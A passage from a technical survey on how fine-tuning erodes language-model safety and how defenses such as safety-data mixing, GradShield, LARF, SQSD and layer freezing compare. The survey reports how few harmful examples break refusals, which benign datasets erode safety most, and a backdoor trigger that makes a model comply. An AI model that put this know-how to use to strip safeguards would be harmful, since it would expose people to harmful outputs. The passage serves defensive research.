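| SafeInstr | 5.8% / 21.4% | 6.4% / 94.7% | 7.2% / 19.5% |
| Lisa | 1.8% / 20.0% | 6.6% / 95.1% | 1.2% / 17.1% |
| LwF | 2.7% / 20.4% | 2.1% / 94.5% | 4.3% / 18.3% |
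| DER | 2.3% / 20.8% | 5.9% / 94.3% | 1.7% / 19.5% |

SafeInstr had a much lower average harmful rate than Safe LoRA (6.5% compared with 44.1%) and similar task scores. SafeInstr prevented at least 92% of the loss of safety and Safe LoRA at least 45%. These minimums assume that the model answered no harmful requests before fine-tuning. Safe LoRA is the only method in this table that projects the weight update onto a supposed safety subspace, and the experiment did not include SPPFT or GuardSpace.

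Alssum and colleagues conclude that DER offers the best balance of safety and usefulness. In the table, however, at least one of two other methods has a lower harmful rate than DER on each task. These are Lisa, which also uses safety data during fine-tuning, and LwF, which uses no safety examples and penalizes changes in the model's final hidden state on the customer's own data. The case for DER therefore depends on their other tests. When harmful examples made up 20% of the data, LwF's harmful rate on mathematics rose to 55.6%, while DER's was 3.5%. On Mistral-7B, DER had a harmful rate of 7.1% and Lisa 19.5%. On Gemma-2B, Lisa was safer (0.6% compared with 4.0%) but solved only 21.0% of the mathematics problems, while DER solved 32.6%. These results support the choice of DER, but not the abstract's broader claim that it outperforms the other methods.

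DER also beat SafeInstr, with an average harmful rate of 3.3%, but besides using recorded logits, it may have shown the model safety examples more often. Training on 5,000 examples for three passes in batches of five takes 3,000 steps. If DER draws even one stored example at each step, it shows the model 3,000 safety examples, counting repeats. Ordinary mixing would show each of the 250 safety examples three times, or 750 in total. Running SafeInstr with as many repetitions as DER would separate the effect of repetition from that of the logits.

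A-GEM is a simpler relative of SPF, the gradient projection in the previous section. When the customer's gradient gᵤ conflicts with a safety gradient gₛ computed from the stored examples, A-GEM removes one direction overall, where SPF removes about ten per weight matrix:

gᵤ − (gᵤ · gₛ / ‖gₛ‖²) · gₛ

With A-GEM, the harmful rate stayed at 1.6% or below after training on harmless data but rose to between 6.8% and 16.6% with harmful data. SPF lost almost no safety in its developers' tests with 100 harmful examples. The extra directions could explain the difference, but so could the number of harmful examples, since A-GEM was tested with 500 in mathematics and reviews and 1,000 in code. Nobody has tested the two methods side by side.

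Replay had an advantage in this experiment because the stored examples came from the same collection that the researchers had used to align the model. Few developers release that data, so someone who downloads a model usually can't replay it.

### Where mixing fails against harmful data

Hu and colleagues obtained a very different result for SafeInstr when they compared it with their filter, GradShield. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 1,000 dialogues with summaries and 100 examples from one of three datasets that damage safety. LATharm pairs harmful questions with direct, detailed answers. RTA comes from conversations in which people tried to provoke a model into toxic replies. The third set contains the identity-shifting dialogues from 2023. The table shows the share of 100 AdvBench requests that the model did not explicitly refuse.

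| Defense | LATharm | RTA | Identity-shifting |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 16% | 75% |
| Safe LoRA | 99% | 18% | 62% |
| SafeInstr | 93% | 0% | 8% |
| BackdoorAlign | 84% | 2% | 11% |
| GradShield | 1% | 6% | 1% |

Mixing in 100 safety examples hardly helped with LATharm. The rates of harmful answers come from a keyword search, but GPT-4.1's scores also showed the failure, with the SafeInstr model's answers averaging 4.85 out of 5 for harmfulness. SafeInstr did no better when the researchers replaced the dialogues with news articles, mathematics or science questions, leaving rates of 93% to 96%. With the two other damaging sets, it prevented most or all of the loss of safety. On RTA, both mixing methods left lower rates than GradShield did, although Hu and colleagues write that GradShield consistently outperforms the baselines.

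BackdoorAlign is a variant of mixing that needs fewer safety examples. The provider puts a secret prefix in front of each one during training and adds the same prefix to users' requests after deployment. The model learns to refuse harmful requests whenever the prefix is present. This reverses the 2023 backdoor of Qi and colleagues, whose trigger made the model comply. Hu and colleagues tested BackdoorAlign with 11 safety examples and a 150-token prefix. It did better than SafeInstr with LATharm and all five kinds of task data, although SafeInstr had nine times as many examples. Its rates there still ranged from 61% to 84%. The method also requires control over the prompt, so it can't protect a model once the provider hands over the weights.

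The ratio of safety examples to harmful ones does not explain why SafeInstr succeeded in one study and failed in the other. Hu and colleagues used one safety example for every harmful one, while Alssum and colleagues used one for every two. Plain fine-tuning in the earlier study raised harmful rates to at least 77%, so weak harmful data does not explain the difference either.

The training settings are a more likely cause. Hu and colleagues used a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, twice that of Alssum and colleagues. LoRA also multiplies the learned correction by a fixed factor, which was 4 in Hu and colleagues' experiments and 0.5 in Alssum and colleagues'. Each training step in Hu and colleagues' experiments could therefore change the model much more. The studies also started from different models. Alssum and colleagues reused safety examples from their model's own alignment, while Hu and colleagues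 used the set that Bianchi and colleagues had published.

The model may instead have learned to refuse requests that resemble the safety examples and answer those that resemble LATharm. The two sets contain opposite responses to harmful requests, but a model can learn both if it can tell the sets apart by wording or topic, as GPT-3.5 Turbo did in the 2023 backdoor experiment. It would then answer the AdvBench requests if they resembled LATharm more closely. One could check this by asking the fine-tuned model the questions from the safety set. If it still refused those, mixing would have taught it refusals that did not carry over to other requests.

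### Safety examples that make a model less safe

The content of the safety data can matter more than its quantity, even when the customer's data are harmless. In *DataRx*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models on seven ordinary tasks, including mathematics, medical questions, translation and code. For every 100 task examples, they added one safety example from either BeaverTails or Aegis, two public collections. The table gives the harmful rate, averaged over the seven tasks and three test sets.

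| Safety data | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2% | 19.1% | 78.8% |
| BeaverTails, random | 59.2% | 50.1% | 88.3% |
| BeaverTails, refusals only | 27.9% | 22.7% | 71.7% |
| BeaverTails, chosen by DataRx | 13.7% | 12.3% | 62.4% |
| Aegis, random | 7.5% | 13.8% | 37.8% |
| Aegis, refusals only | 6.0% | 5.7% | 32.9% |
| Aegis, chosen by DataRx | 4.3% | 4.6% | 30.0% |

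Mixing in random examples from BeaverTails nearly tripled Llama-3's harmful rate, while the same number from Aegis cut it by almost two thirds. Another laboratory also saw the rate rise with BeaverTails. Fang and colleagues removed every BeaverTails entry labeled unsafe and used the rest as 10% of their training data, and Llama-3's harmful rate rose from 6.3% to 31.6%.

One of the examples that DataRx ranks lowest suggests why. The user asks how to slip an insect into someone's food. The supposedly safe reference answer is a story about a friend who enjoys eating bugs, and it starts to suggest the easiest way to do what the user asked. Llama-3 refused this request before fine-tuning, so training on the example would teach it to comply.

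DataRx tries to find examples that teach the model something it lacks. It first averages the model's hidden states for 100 refusals and for 100 compliant answers, which gives two reference points in each layer. The refusal score of a request and its answer is

cosine similarity to the refusal average − cosine similarity to the compliance average

averaged over all layers. DataRx then subtracts the score of the model's own answer from the score of the reference answer and keeps the examples with the largest differences. For a request about defacing Mount Rushmore, the reference refusal scored 0.14 and the model's own rambling answer −0.10, so the example earned 0.24. For a request about robbing the Louvre, the model already refused, and the example earned −0.02.

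Most of DataRx's gain over random sampling on BeaverTails comes from using only refusals of harmful requests. The paper does not describe any such filter for the random samples. The "refusals only" rows are for a method that keeps only refusals and spreads them evenly over categories of harm, and it achieved 64% to 73% of DataRx's improvement over random sampling. A provider could get most of the benefit by discarding examples in which the supposedly safe answer doesn't refuse.

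A smaller experiment gives better support to the remaining idea, that examples help more when the model gets them wrong. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues divided harmful requests from Aegis into those the model already refused and those it answered unsafely. They attached the same one-sentence refusal to every request, so the quality of the answers could not differ between the groups. In all three models, training on the second group led to lower rates of harmful responses than training on the first.

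Mixing can be applied to any customer's task, but even good safety data did not help equally with all of them. Random Aegis examples cut Mistral's harmful rate from 90% to 28% when the task was school mathematics, but only from 82% to 81% for writing code and from 68% to 67% for translation.

### Generating the safety data from the model itself

Most developers keep their alignment data secret, so GR-SAP has the model generate its own safety examples. Fang and colleagues tell the model that it once refused a request on a certain topic, such as theft or hate speech, and begin its reply so that it has to fill in the request. They do this 512 times for each of 38 topics, filter the results, and have the model answer the remaining requests. When a separate classifier, WildGuard, marks an answer as unsafe, they tell the model that the request is harmful, ask it to refuse, and keep the new answer.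 The procedure takes about 13 minutes per model on one H100 GPU.

Generated examples replaced 10% of the customer's data, so the training set kept its original size. The table gives average harmful rates on four test sets after fine-tuning on five harmless tasks.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | No safety data | Aegis | GR-SAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.6% | 1.0% | 2.5% | 0.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | 3.7% | 6.3% | 3.6% | 0.6% |
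| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.4% | 16.4% | 11.8% | 10.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 37.3% | 45.5% | 12.8% | 13.7% |

GR-SAP left every model safer than it had been before fine-tuning. For Llama-3, the share of erosion prevented is about 220%, so most of the method's effect was to improve the model's safety beyond its original level. Plain fine-tuning also caused little erosion, adding only 2.6 points to Llama-3's harmful rate. The learning rate peaked at 2×10⁻⁶, a hundredth of the rate in the DataRx experiments.

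OLMo-2 is the only one of the four models whose original alignment data are public, so the researchers could compare those data with the data GR-SAP generates. Mixing in the original data gave a harmful rate of 0.6%, almost the same as GR-SAP's 0.5%. But fine-tuning did little damage to OLMo-2's safety to begin with, so this result can't establish that generated data work as well as the originals in harder conditions.

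In Llama-3, most of the improvement came from correcting the generated answers, although the method is named after generative replay, the source of its data. Training on the model's unedited answers left a harmful rate of 5.9%, only slightly below the 6.3% without any safety data. Removing the unsafe answers lowered the rate to 5.0%, and replacing them with refusals lowered it to 0.6%. As in the DataRx experiment, the most useful examples were requests that the model had previously answered badly. The same classifier, WildGuard, selected the answers to correct and scored the final test. This may exaggerate the improvement, because the model could learn to give answers that WildGuard in particular rates as safe.

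More safety data did not always help. When Fang and colleagues raised the share of safety data from 10% to 30%, Llama-3's harmful rate on one test of jailbreak prompts rose from 0.9% to 8.1% after training on mathematics. They suggest that so much added data may blur the model's safety boundaries. A shortage of corrected refusals could also explain the rise. They aimed for half of the safety data to be corrected refusals, which requires about 360 of them at a 10% share and 1,075 at 30%. Typically, fewer than a tenth of the generated answers were unsafe, so the supply may have run out, leaving mostly examples that had helped little in the earlier test. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues also found that adding more Aegis data sometimes raised the harmful rate.

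### What a fair comparison holds equal

Given these results, it is easy to choose a version of mixing that loses, so a fair test of parameter protection should give both methods the same safety data, including the original alignment data if either method may use it. GuardSpace had several hundred harmful prompts for its projector, while SafeInstr had about ten safety examples in the same comparison. The provider could have asked the aligned model to answer GuardSpace's prompts and mixed the refusals into the training data with almost no extra work.

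The amount of training also has to match across the methods being compared. Adding safety examples increases the number of training steps, while replacing task examples with them, as GR-SAP does, removes some of the customer's data. Either choice is reasonable if every method follows it. Experimenters should count how often the model sees each safety example, since a replay method may repeat a small set many times.

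The prompt template, the fixed wording and layout around each request, can also affect the result. If all the task examples are multiple-choice questions and all the safety examples are conversations, a model may learn to associate refusal with the conversational format. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues tested a method that rewrites the safety data in the style of the task. With Aegis, it lowered the average harmful rate from 13.8% to 9.6% in Qwen2.5 and from 37.8% to 30.1% in Mistral. The language model that rewrote the data may also have changed the content of the answers, so the change in format may not explain the whole improvement.

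Developers usually adjust a new method until it works, and they should put similar effort into the baseline. For mixing, that means trying several amounts and sources of safety data and several weights λ, then choosing among them using validation requests that do not appear in the final test. Hu and colleagues used SafeInstr's published 100 examples and describe no such search. Alssum and colleagues varied the number of safety examples for DER and Lisa but kept SafeInstr at 5%. GuardSpace's comparison is even weaker because it gave SafeInstr so few safety examples.

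## Harmless training data: why the choice of dataset changes the result

Tests of fine-tuning by honest customers use harmless data, but some harmless datasets reduce a model's safety far more than others. A defense has little loss of safety to prevent when the dataset causes almost none.

### Five common datasets

For each dataset, the table shows an invented item in the dataset's format and the harmful rate before and after plain fine-tuning. The Alpaca and Dolly figures come from *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025), which fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct three times on each dataset, using 1,000 random examples each time. The GSM8K figures come from the RSN-Tune and GuardSpace experiments, which both used Llama-2-7B-Chat.

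| Dataset | Contents | Invented item | Harmful rate, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | Open-ended instructions, answered by an OpenAI model | "Suggest three ways to save water at home." Answer: a numbered list | 11.3% → 25.0% |
| Dolly | Open-ended instructions, answered by people | "Why do leaves change color?" Answer: a short paragraph | 11.3% → 55.3% |
| GSM8K | School mathematics problems | "Ana has 3 bags of 4 apples and eats 2. How many are left?" Answer: 3 × 4 = 12, 12 − 2 = 10 | 0% → 41%; 2.4% → 8.8% |
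| SST-2 | Sentences from film reviews, sorted by sentiment | "A dull and lifeless sequel." Answer: negative | almost no change |
| AGNews | News articles, sorted by topic | "Central bank leaves interest rates unchanged." Answer: business | 2.4% → 17.6%, but with 10% harmful examples |

The rows come from different studies, so they don't give a reliable ranking. The two results for GSM8K differ almost fivefold, although the model and the dataset were the same. Comparisons within one study are more reliable. Alssum and colleagues used the same model throughout and measured a rate of harmful responses about ten times as high after fine-tuning on mathematics as after fine-tuning on film reviews. Classification may do less damage because the answer is a single word, which gives the model almost no practice in writing the long, helpful text needed to fulfil a harmful request.

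How much safety a model loses also depends on the test requests. The figures for Alpaca and Dolly come from DirectHarm4, a benchmark with four categories of request that fine-tuned models are especially likely to answer. On HEx-PHI, the instructions that Qi and colleagues wrote, the harmful rate of the models trained on Alpaca fell from 8.6% to 6.6%, so a researcher who used only HEx-PHI would have found no loss of safety for a method to prevent.

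### Training a model on its own answers

Fraser and colleagues at the National Research Council of Canada fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on its own answers to the Dolly and Alpaca questions to separate the effects of the data's content from those of the fine-tuning process. This process included compressing the weights to 4 bits, adding a LoRA adapter and taking more than 1,100 training steps.

After one pass over the version of Dolly with answers the model wrote itself, the model was safer than before training. Further passes left it slightly less safe than at the start, but the original answers did far more damage. The two versions differed only in their answers, but those differed in facts, wording, length and layout, and the experiment doesn't show which of these matters. Human authorship is not necessary for the damage, since a language model wrote the original Alpaca answers.

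There is a mathematical reason to expect little damage from self-written answers. Suppose the model draws an answer a to a question u from its own probability distribution p. The average gradient of the answer's log-probability is then

Σₐ p(a | u; θ) · ∇ log p(a | u; θ) = Σₐ ∇p(a | u; θ) = ∇1 = 0

because the probabilities always add up to 1. At the start of training, such answers on average push the weights in no particular direction. The experiment therefore leaves open whether the original answers are especially bad for safety or whether any data that moved the weights as far would do similar damage.

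The starting model adds some doubt about why compliance rose. Fraser and colleagues call Llama-3.2-1B instruction-tuned, but they link to the version without "Instruct" in its name, which is Meta's pretrained base model. A base model often responds to a harmful request with irrelevant text. Training on Dolly would teach it to answer questions in general, so part of the rise in compliance could come from this new skill and not from a loss of refusal. Training on the model's own answers would teach it much less of this skill. Repeating the experiment with the Instruct version would show how much this matters.

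### Scoring examples with LARF

Examples within one dataset also differ in their effect on safety. LARF (layer-aware representation filtering), a method by Li, Li and colleagues, scores every example so that a provider can remove the riskiest ones before training.

LARF first uses a variant of the scaling test from SPPFT to find the layer that most affects refusal. This was layer 13 in Llama-3 and Llama-3.1, and layer 18 in Qwen2.5. LARF then gives an example a high score if its hidden state at that layer is more similar to the average hidden state for compliant answers to harmful requests than to the average for refusals. This is the refusal score from DataRx with the sign reversed, computed at one layer instead of all layers.

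To check the scores, Li, Li and colleagues fine-tuned each model on the 1,000 lowest-scoring examples, 1,000 random examples, or the 1,000 highest-scoring examples. The table gives the rates of harmful responses on DirectHarm4.

| Model and dataset | Before training | Lowest scores | Random | Highest scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, Alpaca | 11.3% | 0.8% | 25.0% | 52.0% |
| Llama-3-8B, Dolly | 11.3% | 7.5% | 55.3% | 79.3% |
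| Llama-3.1-8B, Alpaca | 13.3% | 0.3% | 22.5% | 49.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Dolly | 13.3% | 3.8% | 54.0% | 84.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Alpaca | 9.3% | 0.3% | 27.5% | 44.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Dolly | 9.3% | 9.5% | 50.5% | 83.8% |

In five of the six cases, training on the lowest-scoring examples made the model safer than it had been before. Some of these examples may have been refusals. Qi and colleagues removed Alpaca's safety-related examples before using it, but Li, Li and colleagues describe no such step. If those examples were still in the dataset, LARF would give them low scores, and training on them would amount to safety-data mixing.

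Filtering helped much less when the provider kept most of the data. Li, Li and colleagues took 10,000 examples of code, medical questions or mathematics and removed the 2,000 with the highest scores. Compared with a random selection, this lowered the harmful rate by an average of 2.7 percentage points across three models and three tasks. The rate fell from 28.0% to 22.0% for Llama-3 trained on code but stayed at 14.5% for Llama-3.1 trained on mathematics. Task scores hardly changed, and scoring all of Alpaca took only half an hour on one GPU. Li, Li and colleagues accept that filtering alone can't fully prevent the loss of safety.

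### Lists and long answers

Earlier work by He and colleagues found that harmless examples with lists, bullet points or mathematical formats did the most damage. LARF's scores fit this pattern. Among the 1,000 Alpaca examples with the highest scores, between 516 and 872 had point-by-point answers, depending on the model, compared with an average of 276 per 1,000. Answers in this top 1,000 were also about two and a half times as long as the average. Li, Li and colleagues suggest that long, structured answers work against a model's habit of answering harmful requests with a short refusal.

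Lists can't be the whole explanation, because only three or four of the 1,000 highest-scoring examples in the medical dataset contained a list. The answers in those examples were still longer than average. Rewriting the same answers as prose, or shortening them, would separate the effects of layout, length and content.

Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, suspected that uniform data are harmful whatever their format. They sorted Alpaca into 20 clusters with similar hidden states and fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 examples from a cluster of list questions. A later version reports that this training raised the harmful rate from 0% to 56.3%. Training on the 100 Alpaca examples most similar to harmful data, chosen by the method of He and colleagues, produced a rate of 40.7%. The cluster was both uniform and full of lists, so this result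 doesn't show which property raised the rate.

### Similarity to the original safety data

In their main experiment, Hsiung and colleagues tested whether safety is more fragile when the customer's data resemble the examples originally used to make the model safe, as they suspected. Because those safety examples are rarely public, they aligned base versions of Llama-2 themselves, using harmful requests from BeaverTails with safe answers.

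For each safety example, they measured the average cosine similarity between its hidden state and those of the customer's examples. They aligned separate models on the most similar safety examples, a random selection, or the least similar, then fine-tuned each model on Alpaca or SAMSum, a set of chat conversations with summaries. Each cell lists the harmful rates in that order.

| Model and number of safety examples | Before fine-tuning | After Alpaca | After SAMSum |
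|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, 1,000 | 21.7% / 21.7% / 21.3% | 48.3% / 56.3% / 45.3% | 55.0% / 48.7% / 47.7% |
| 7B, 5,000 | 7.0% / 6.7% / 6.7% | 44.7% / 41.3% / 39.7% | 39.0% / 36.7% / 35.7% |
| 13B, 1,000 | 30.0% / 28.7% / 24.7% | 56.0% / 59.3% / 50.3% | 85.7% / 80.0% / 77.0% |
| 13B, 5,000 | 16.7% / 11.3% / 10.3% | 52.8% / 53.3% / 48.7% | 80.3% / 76.3% / 70.0% |

The least similar safety data gave the lowest harmful rate in all eight comparisons, which supports the hypothesis. But after training on Alpaca, the random selection did worse than the most similar examples in three of four cases, so the damage did not rise steadily with similarity. The largest gap, 10.3 points for the 13B model after SAMSum, is partly due to the starting models, since the one aligned on the most similar examples already had a harmful rate about 6 points higher before fine-tuning. Similarity may contribute to the loss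 of safety, but every model became far less safe after fine-tuning, even when aligned on the least similar data.

### Drift toward harmful weights

LARF looks at hidden states, while Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, follow the weights during training. They define a danger direction as the change in weights caused by training on unsafe answers. A safety direction comes from training the model to prefer safe answers. If V is one of these directions and θ₀ and θₜ are the weights at the start and after t steps, the drift along V is

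(θₜ − θ₀) · V / ‖V‖

Training three models on Dolly or Alpaca moved their weights steadily along the danger direction and hardly at all along the safety direction. In Qwen3-8B, most of this drift happened early, before most of the safety loss. A model may therefore drift some distance before its safety collapses.

The "danger direction" may not be specific to danger. Training on unsafe answers also teaches a model to answer questions in general, as training on Dolly does, so the two updates could overlap for reasons unrelated to danger. Ponkshe and colleagues found such an overlap between updates from harmful training and updates from training on mathematics. A direction derived from a different harmless dataset would be a useful control.

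SQSD, the scoring method built on these directions, computes the weight change that one training step on an example would cause. It scores the example by how much more that change points toward danger than toward safety. To test the scores, Wang and colleagues ranked the examples in Dolly by risk, took five groups of 1,000 from the top of the ranking to the bottom, and trained a separate model on each group. They did the same with LARF. The table shows the harmful rates of these models. The SQSD results are for the version that uses unsafe answers from BeaverTails.

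| Model | Method | Highest risk | Second | Third | Fourth | Lowest risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | SQSD | 71.3% | 29.5% | 10.2% | 7.3% | 2.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | LARF | 84.2% | 70.9% | 12.7% | 18.9% | 1.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | SQSD | 79.8% | 57.3% | 37.5% | 5.3% | 4.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | LARF | 61.3% | 68.7% | 33.1% | 43.8% | 11.1% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | SQSD | 45.3% | 14.7% | 5.5% | 2.6% | 0.4% |
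| Llama-2-7B-Chat | LARF | 1.3% | 3.5% | 15.8% | 6.6% | 1.6% |

LARF separated the highest-risk and lowest-risk groups well in the two newer models but failed on Llama-2. SQSD ordered all five groups correctly for each model, although it was the researchers' own method. Its scores also carried over between models. When the researchers ranked the data with Qwen3-8B and trained Qwen3-32B on it, the harmful rate fell from 28.9% in the highest-risk group to 2.0% in the lowest. A provider could therefore use a smaller model to screen data for a large one.

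### Causes inside the model

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) disagree that particular examples are to blame. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, they compared random harmless examples with those whose gradients conflicted most or least with safety, and all three selections did comparable damage. As few as 100 harmless examples raised the rate of harmful responses from near zero to as much as 85.7%. They conclude that conflicting examples can break safety but aren't necessary for it to break.

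This doesn't necessarily contradict the results for SQSD, because gradient conflict may be a bad way to find the risky examples. Wang and colleagues also tested a gradient-based ranking, and it predicted damage poorly. With Qwen3-8B and Dolly, the group ranked most dangerous produced a harmful rate of 3.5%, compared with 38.7% for the middle group.

Guo and colleagues locate the weakness in the last layers, where the model goes from recognizing a harmful request to refusing it. They measured how much small changes in the weights affect the probability of a refusal. After training on 100 harmless examples, this sensitivity rose 11.2-fold in one matrix of the final layer, while the same measure for answers to science questions rose 1.2-fold. The hidden states still carried a growing signal for refusal words, but the signal for compliant openings rose earlier and ended stronger.

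The form of refusals may also matter. Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, argue that a model learns a stock refusal much as it would learn any fixed sentence, and can lose it as easily. They instead trained models to explain why each request was harmful. After later harmless fine-tuning, a Mistral-7B model trained this way answered 70.1% of harmful requests, compared with 86.5% for one trained on stock refusals. Most of that advantage existed before the later training, when the rates were 10.5% and 23.9%. The explanations clearly slowed the loss of safety in only one of three setups, and in Qwen2.5-7B the share of harmful requests answered rose slightly more with explanations than with stock refusals.

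### Choosing harmless data for a test

A test of fine-tuning by honest customers should include at least one open-ended dataset known to erode safety, such as Dolly, alongside the tasks those customers are likely to bring. The study should also report how much safety is lost without a defense, because the share of the loss that a defense prevents is unreliable when the loss is small. On HarmBench, fine-tuning on 1,000 random Dolly examples raised Llama-3.1's harmful rate by 47.5 points, whereas GSM8K raised Llama-2's by only 6.4 points in GuardSpace's harmless run.

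Researchers have to measure this damage on the model they are defending, because the same dataset can affect models differently. Among the models that Hsiung and colleagues aligned, SAMSum did less damage than Alpaca to most of the 7B models but much more to all the 13B models. When Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service, Dolly and Alpaca made the model less harmful, probably because OpenAI had added its own safeguards.

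A dataset's name and the number of examples don't fully describe the training data either. In the SQSD experiment, 1,000 Dolly examples left Llama-3.1 with a harmful rate from 4.7% to 79.8%, depending on which examples the researchers chose. A study that uses small samples should therefore draw several and publish them. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) separates random samples of Alpaca and GSM8K from a "seemingly benign" group, which includes 100 Alpaca examples that other researchers had selected for their effect on safety. Without this distinction, a reader could mistake a deliberate attack for an ordinary customer's upload.

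Tests should still include classification tasks if customers want to train classifiers. But training a model to label film reviews may barely reduce its safety even without a defense. Developers therefore need to test a defense separately on open-ended instructions before they recommend it for that kind of training.

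## Rising shares of harmful examples: where protection gives way

A customer's data can also contain a few harmful examples among many ordinary ones, by accident or because someone hid them there. Researchers use a ratio sweep to find out how much contamination a defense can withstand. They keep the model and training recipe fixed, increase the proportion of harmful examples from run to run, and repeat every run without the defense. The undefended runs are necessary because a higher proportion of harmful examples does more damage, so the harmful rate can rise even if the defense still prevents the same share of that damage.

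### SPPFT with 50, 100 and 200 harmful examples

Li and colleagues ran such a sweep on SPPFT, their method of freezing a block of middle layers. They added 50, 100 or 200 harmful examples to 1,000 ordinary ones and again measured the harmful rate on AdvBench. They also tested Lisa, which trains on both safety data and the customer's data and limits how far the weights drift. The table gives harmful rates, with the share of erosion prevented in parentheses.

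| Model (harmful rate before training) | Harmful examples | No defense | SPPFT | Lisa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat (1.35%) | 50 | 26.0% | 7.9% (73%) | 20.7% (22%) |
| Llama-2-7b-chat (1.35%) | 100 | 53.7% | 25.6% (54%) | 41.4% (23%) |
| Llama-2-7b-chat (1.35%) | 200 | 93.5% | 68.3% (27%) | 80.3% (14%) |
| Phi-3-mini-4k-instruct (0.77%) | 50 | 59.4% | 8.1% (87%) | 41.9% (30%) |
| Phi-3-mini-4k-instruct (0.77%) | 100 | 90.7% | 23.3% (75%) | 61.3% (33%) |
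| Phi-3-mini-4k-instruct (0.77%) | 200 | 98.8% | 78.8% (20%) | 87.4% (12%) |

With 50 harmful examples, plain fine-tuning raised Llama-2's harmful rate from 1.35% to 26.0%. SPPFT held the rate to 7.9%, averting 18.1 points, or 73% of the increase. It averted 28.1 of 52.35 points (54%) with 100 examples and 25.2 of 92.15 (27%) with 200. SPPFT therefore averted between about 18 and 28 points each time, while the increase under plain fine-tuning almost quadrupled. In Phi-3 the protection fell more abruptly, from 67.4 points averted with 100 examples to 20.0 with 200.

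GPT-4's grades on the 1-to-5 scale follow the same pattern. Llama-2's average grade with SPPFT rose from 1.25 to 3.61 over the sweep, so the model was giving harmful answers, not just starting its replies agreeably.

In the table, freezing the layers raised the number of harmful examples needed to do the same damage by a factor of about 1.5 to 2.5, and an attacker can easily supply the extra examples. Llama-2 with SPPFT and 100 harmful examples had almost the same harmful rate as Llama-2 without a defense and 50 examples. Its rate with SPPFT and 200 examples corresponds to about 137 examples without a defense, if the undefended rate rises in a straight line between the measured points. For Phi-3, 200 examples with SPPFT correspond to about 80 without.

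SPPFT beat Lisa in all six comparisons. However, Lisa did much better in Alssum and colleagues' experiments, so its poor results here may be partly due to the setup.

### What "5% harmful" means

A percentage of harmful data can describe quite different training sets. If a set has n ordinary and h harmful examples, Li and colleagues report the ratio p = h/n. The harmful share of the whole set is

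h / (n + h) = p / (1 + p)

A ratio of 5 harmful examples to 100 ordinary ones makes the harmful share of the whole set 4.8%, which is nearly the same figure, but a ratio of 20% is a share of 16.7% and a ratio of 100% is a share of 50%. In the GuardSpace experiments, Zhang and colleagues instead kept the whole set at 1,000 examples, so the customer's own data shrink as the harmful share grows. Their 20% means 200 harmful examples and 800 ordinary ones.

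The size of the training set matters much more. Lee and colleagues, who re-tested layer freezing in 2026, used mixtures of 100 examples each.

| Experiment | Training set described as 5% harmful | Harmful dose | Harmful share |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPPFT, Li and colleagues | 1,000 ordinary + 50 harmful | 50 | 4.8% |
| GuardSpace, Zhang and colleagues | 950 ordinary + 50 harmful | 50 | 5.0% |
| Layer freeze, Lee and colleagues | 95 ordinary + 5 harmful | 5 | 5.0% |

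A rough calculation suggests that the dose could matter more than the share. One pass over N examples in batches of b takes N/b steps. Suppose each step moves the weights by the learning rate η times the average gradient in the batch. If harmful examples have an average gradient g and make up a share s of the data, they contribute

(N/b) · η · s · g = η · h · g / b

over the whole pass, because s · N = h. The size of the dataset cancels out. Adding ordinary examples does not dilute the push from the harmful ones, although the ordinary examples add a push of their own, which may strengthen or oppose it. The calculation assumes that g stays constant during training and that the step size is proportional to the gradient. Neither is quite true, since the model changes as it learns and common optimizers such as AdamW rescale each step.

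### A frozen Llama with 5 to 100 harmful examples

Lee and colleagues varied the number of harmful examples and their share of the training data in separate sweeps on Llama-3.1-8B, freezing the first 18 of its 32 layers. In one sweep, all the training data were harmful and only the number of examples changed. With five examples, the frozen model still refused 91% to 96% of AdvBench requests, about as many as before training. The model refused at most 5% with no layers frozen, and 16% to 24% with the last 18 layers frozen instead. Freezing the first 18 layers still preserved refusals with ten examples, but this protection had collapsed by 25.

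In the other sweep, the training set stayed at 100 examples while harmful examples replaced ordinary ones. Each cell gives the results with nothing frozen, with the lower layers frozen, and with the matched control.

| Harmful share (dose) | Refusal rate | Responses rated unsafe by Llama-Guard |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (5 examples) | 0–10% / 74–92% / 2–6% | 78–94% / 8–16% / 80–90% |
| 15% (15 examples) | 0–2% / 8–14% / 0–2% | 82–98% / 42–66% / 68–96% |
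| 35% (35 examples) | 0–2% / 0–4% / 0–2% | 98–100% / 64–86% / 88–98% |

In this study, the number of harmful examples predicts failure better than their share of the training data. The freeze preserved most refusals with five harmful examples, whether they made up the whole training set or a twentieth of it. It failed when the mixture contained 15, which is consistent with the all-harmful training sets, where it began to fail somewhere between 10 and 25 examples. If the share were decisive, the freeze should have done worse on the five-example set that was entirely harmful than on the mixture with 15.

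The same breaking point does not apply to SPPFT, which kept harmful rates below 9% with 50 harmful examples. The two studies froze different layers in different models, and one trained adapters while the other trained full weights. SPPFT's data also contained ten times as many ordinary examples. An experimenter could separate the effect of the number of harmful examples from the effect of their share by using the same model and recipe to train separately on 5 harmful examples in 100, 50 in 1,000 and 50 in 100. The first two sets have the same share of harmful examples, and the last two have the same number.

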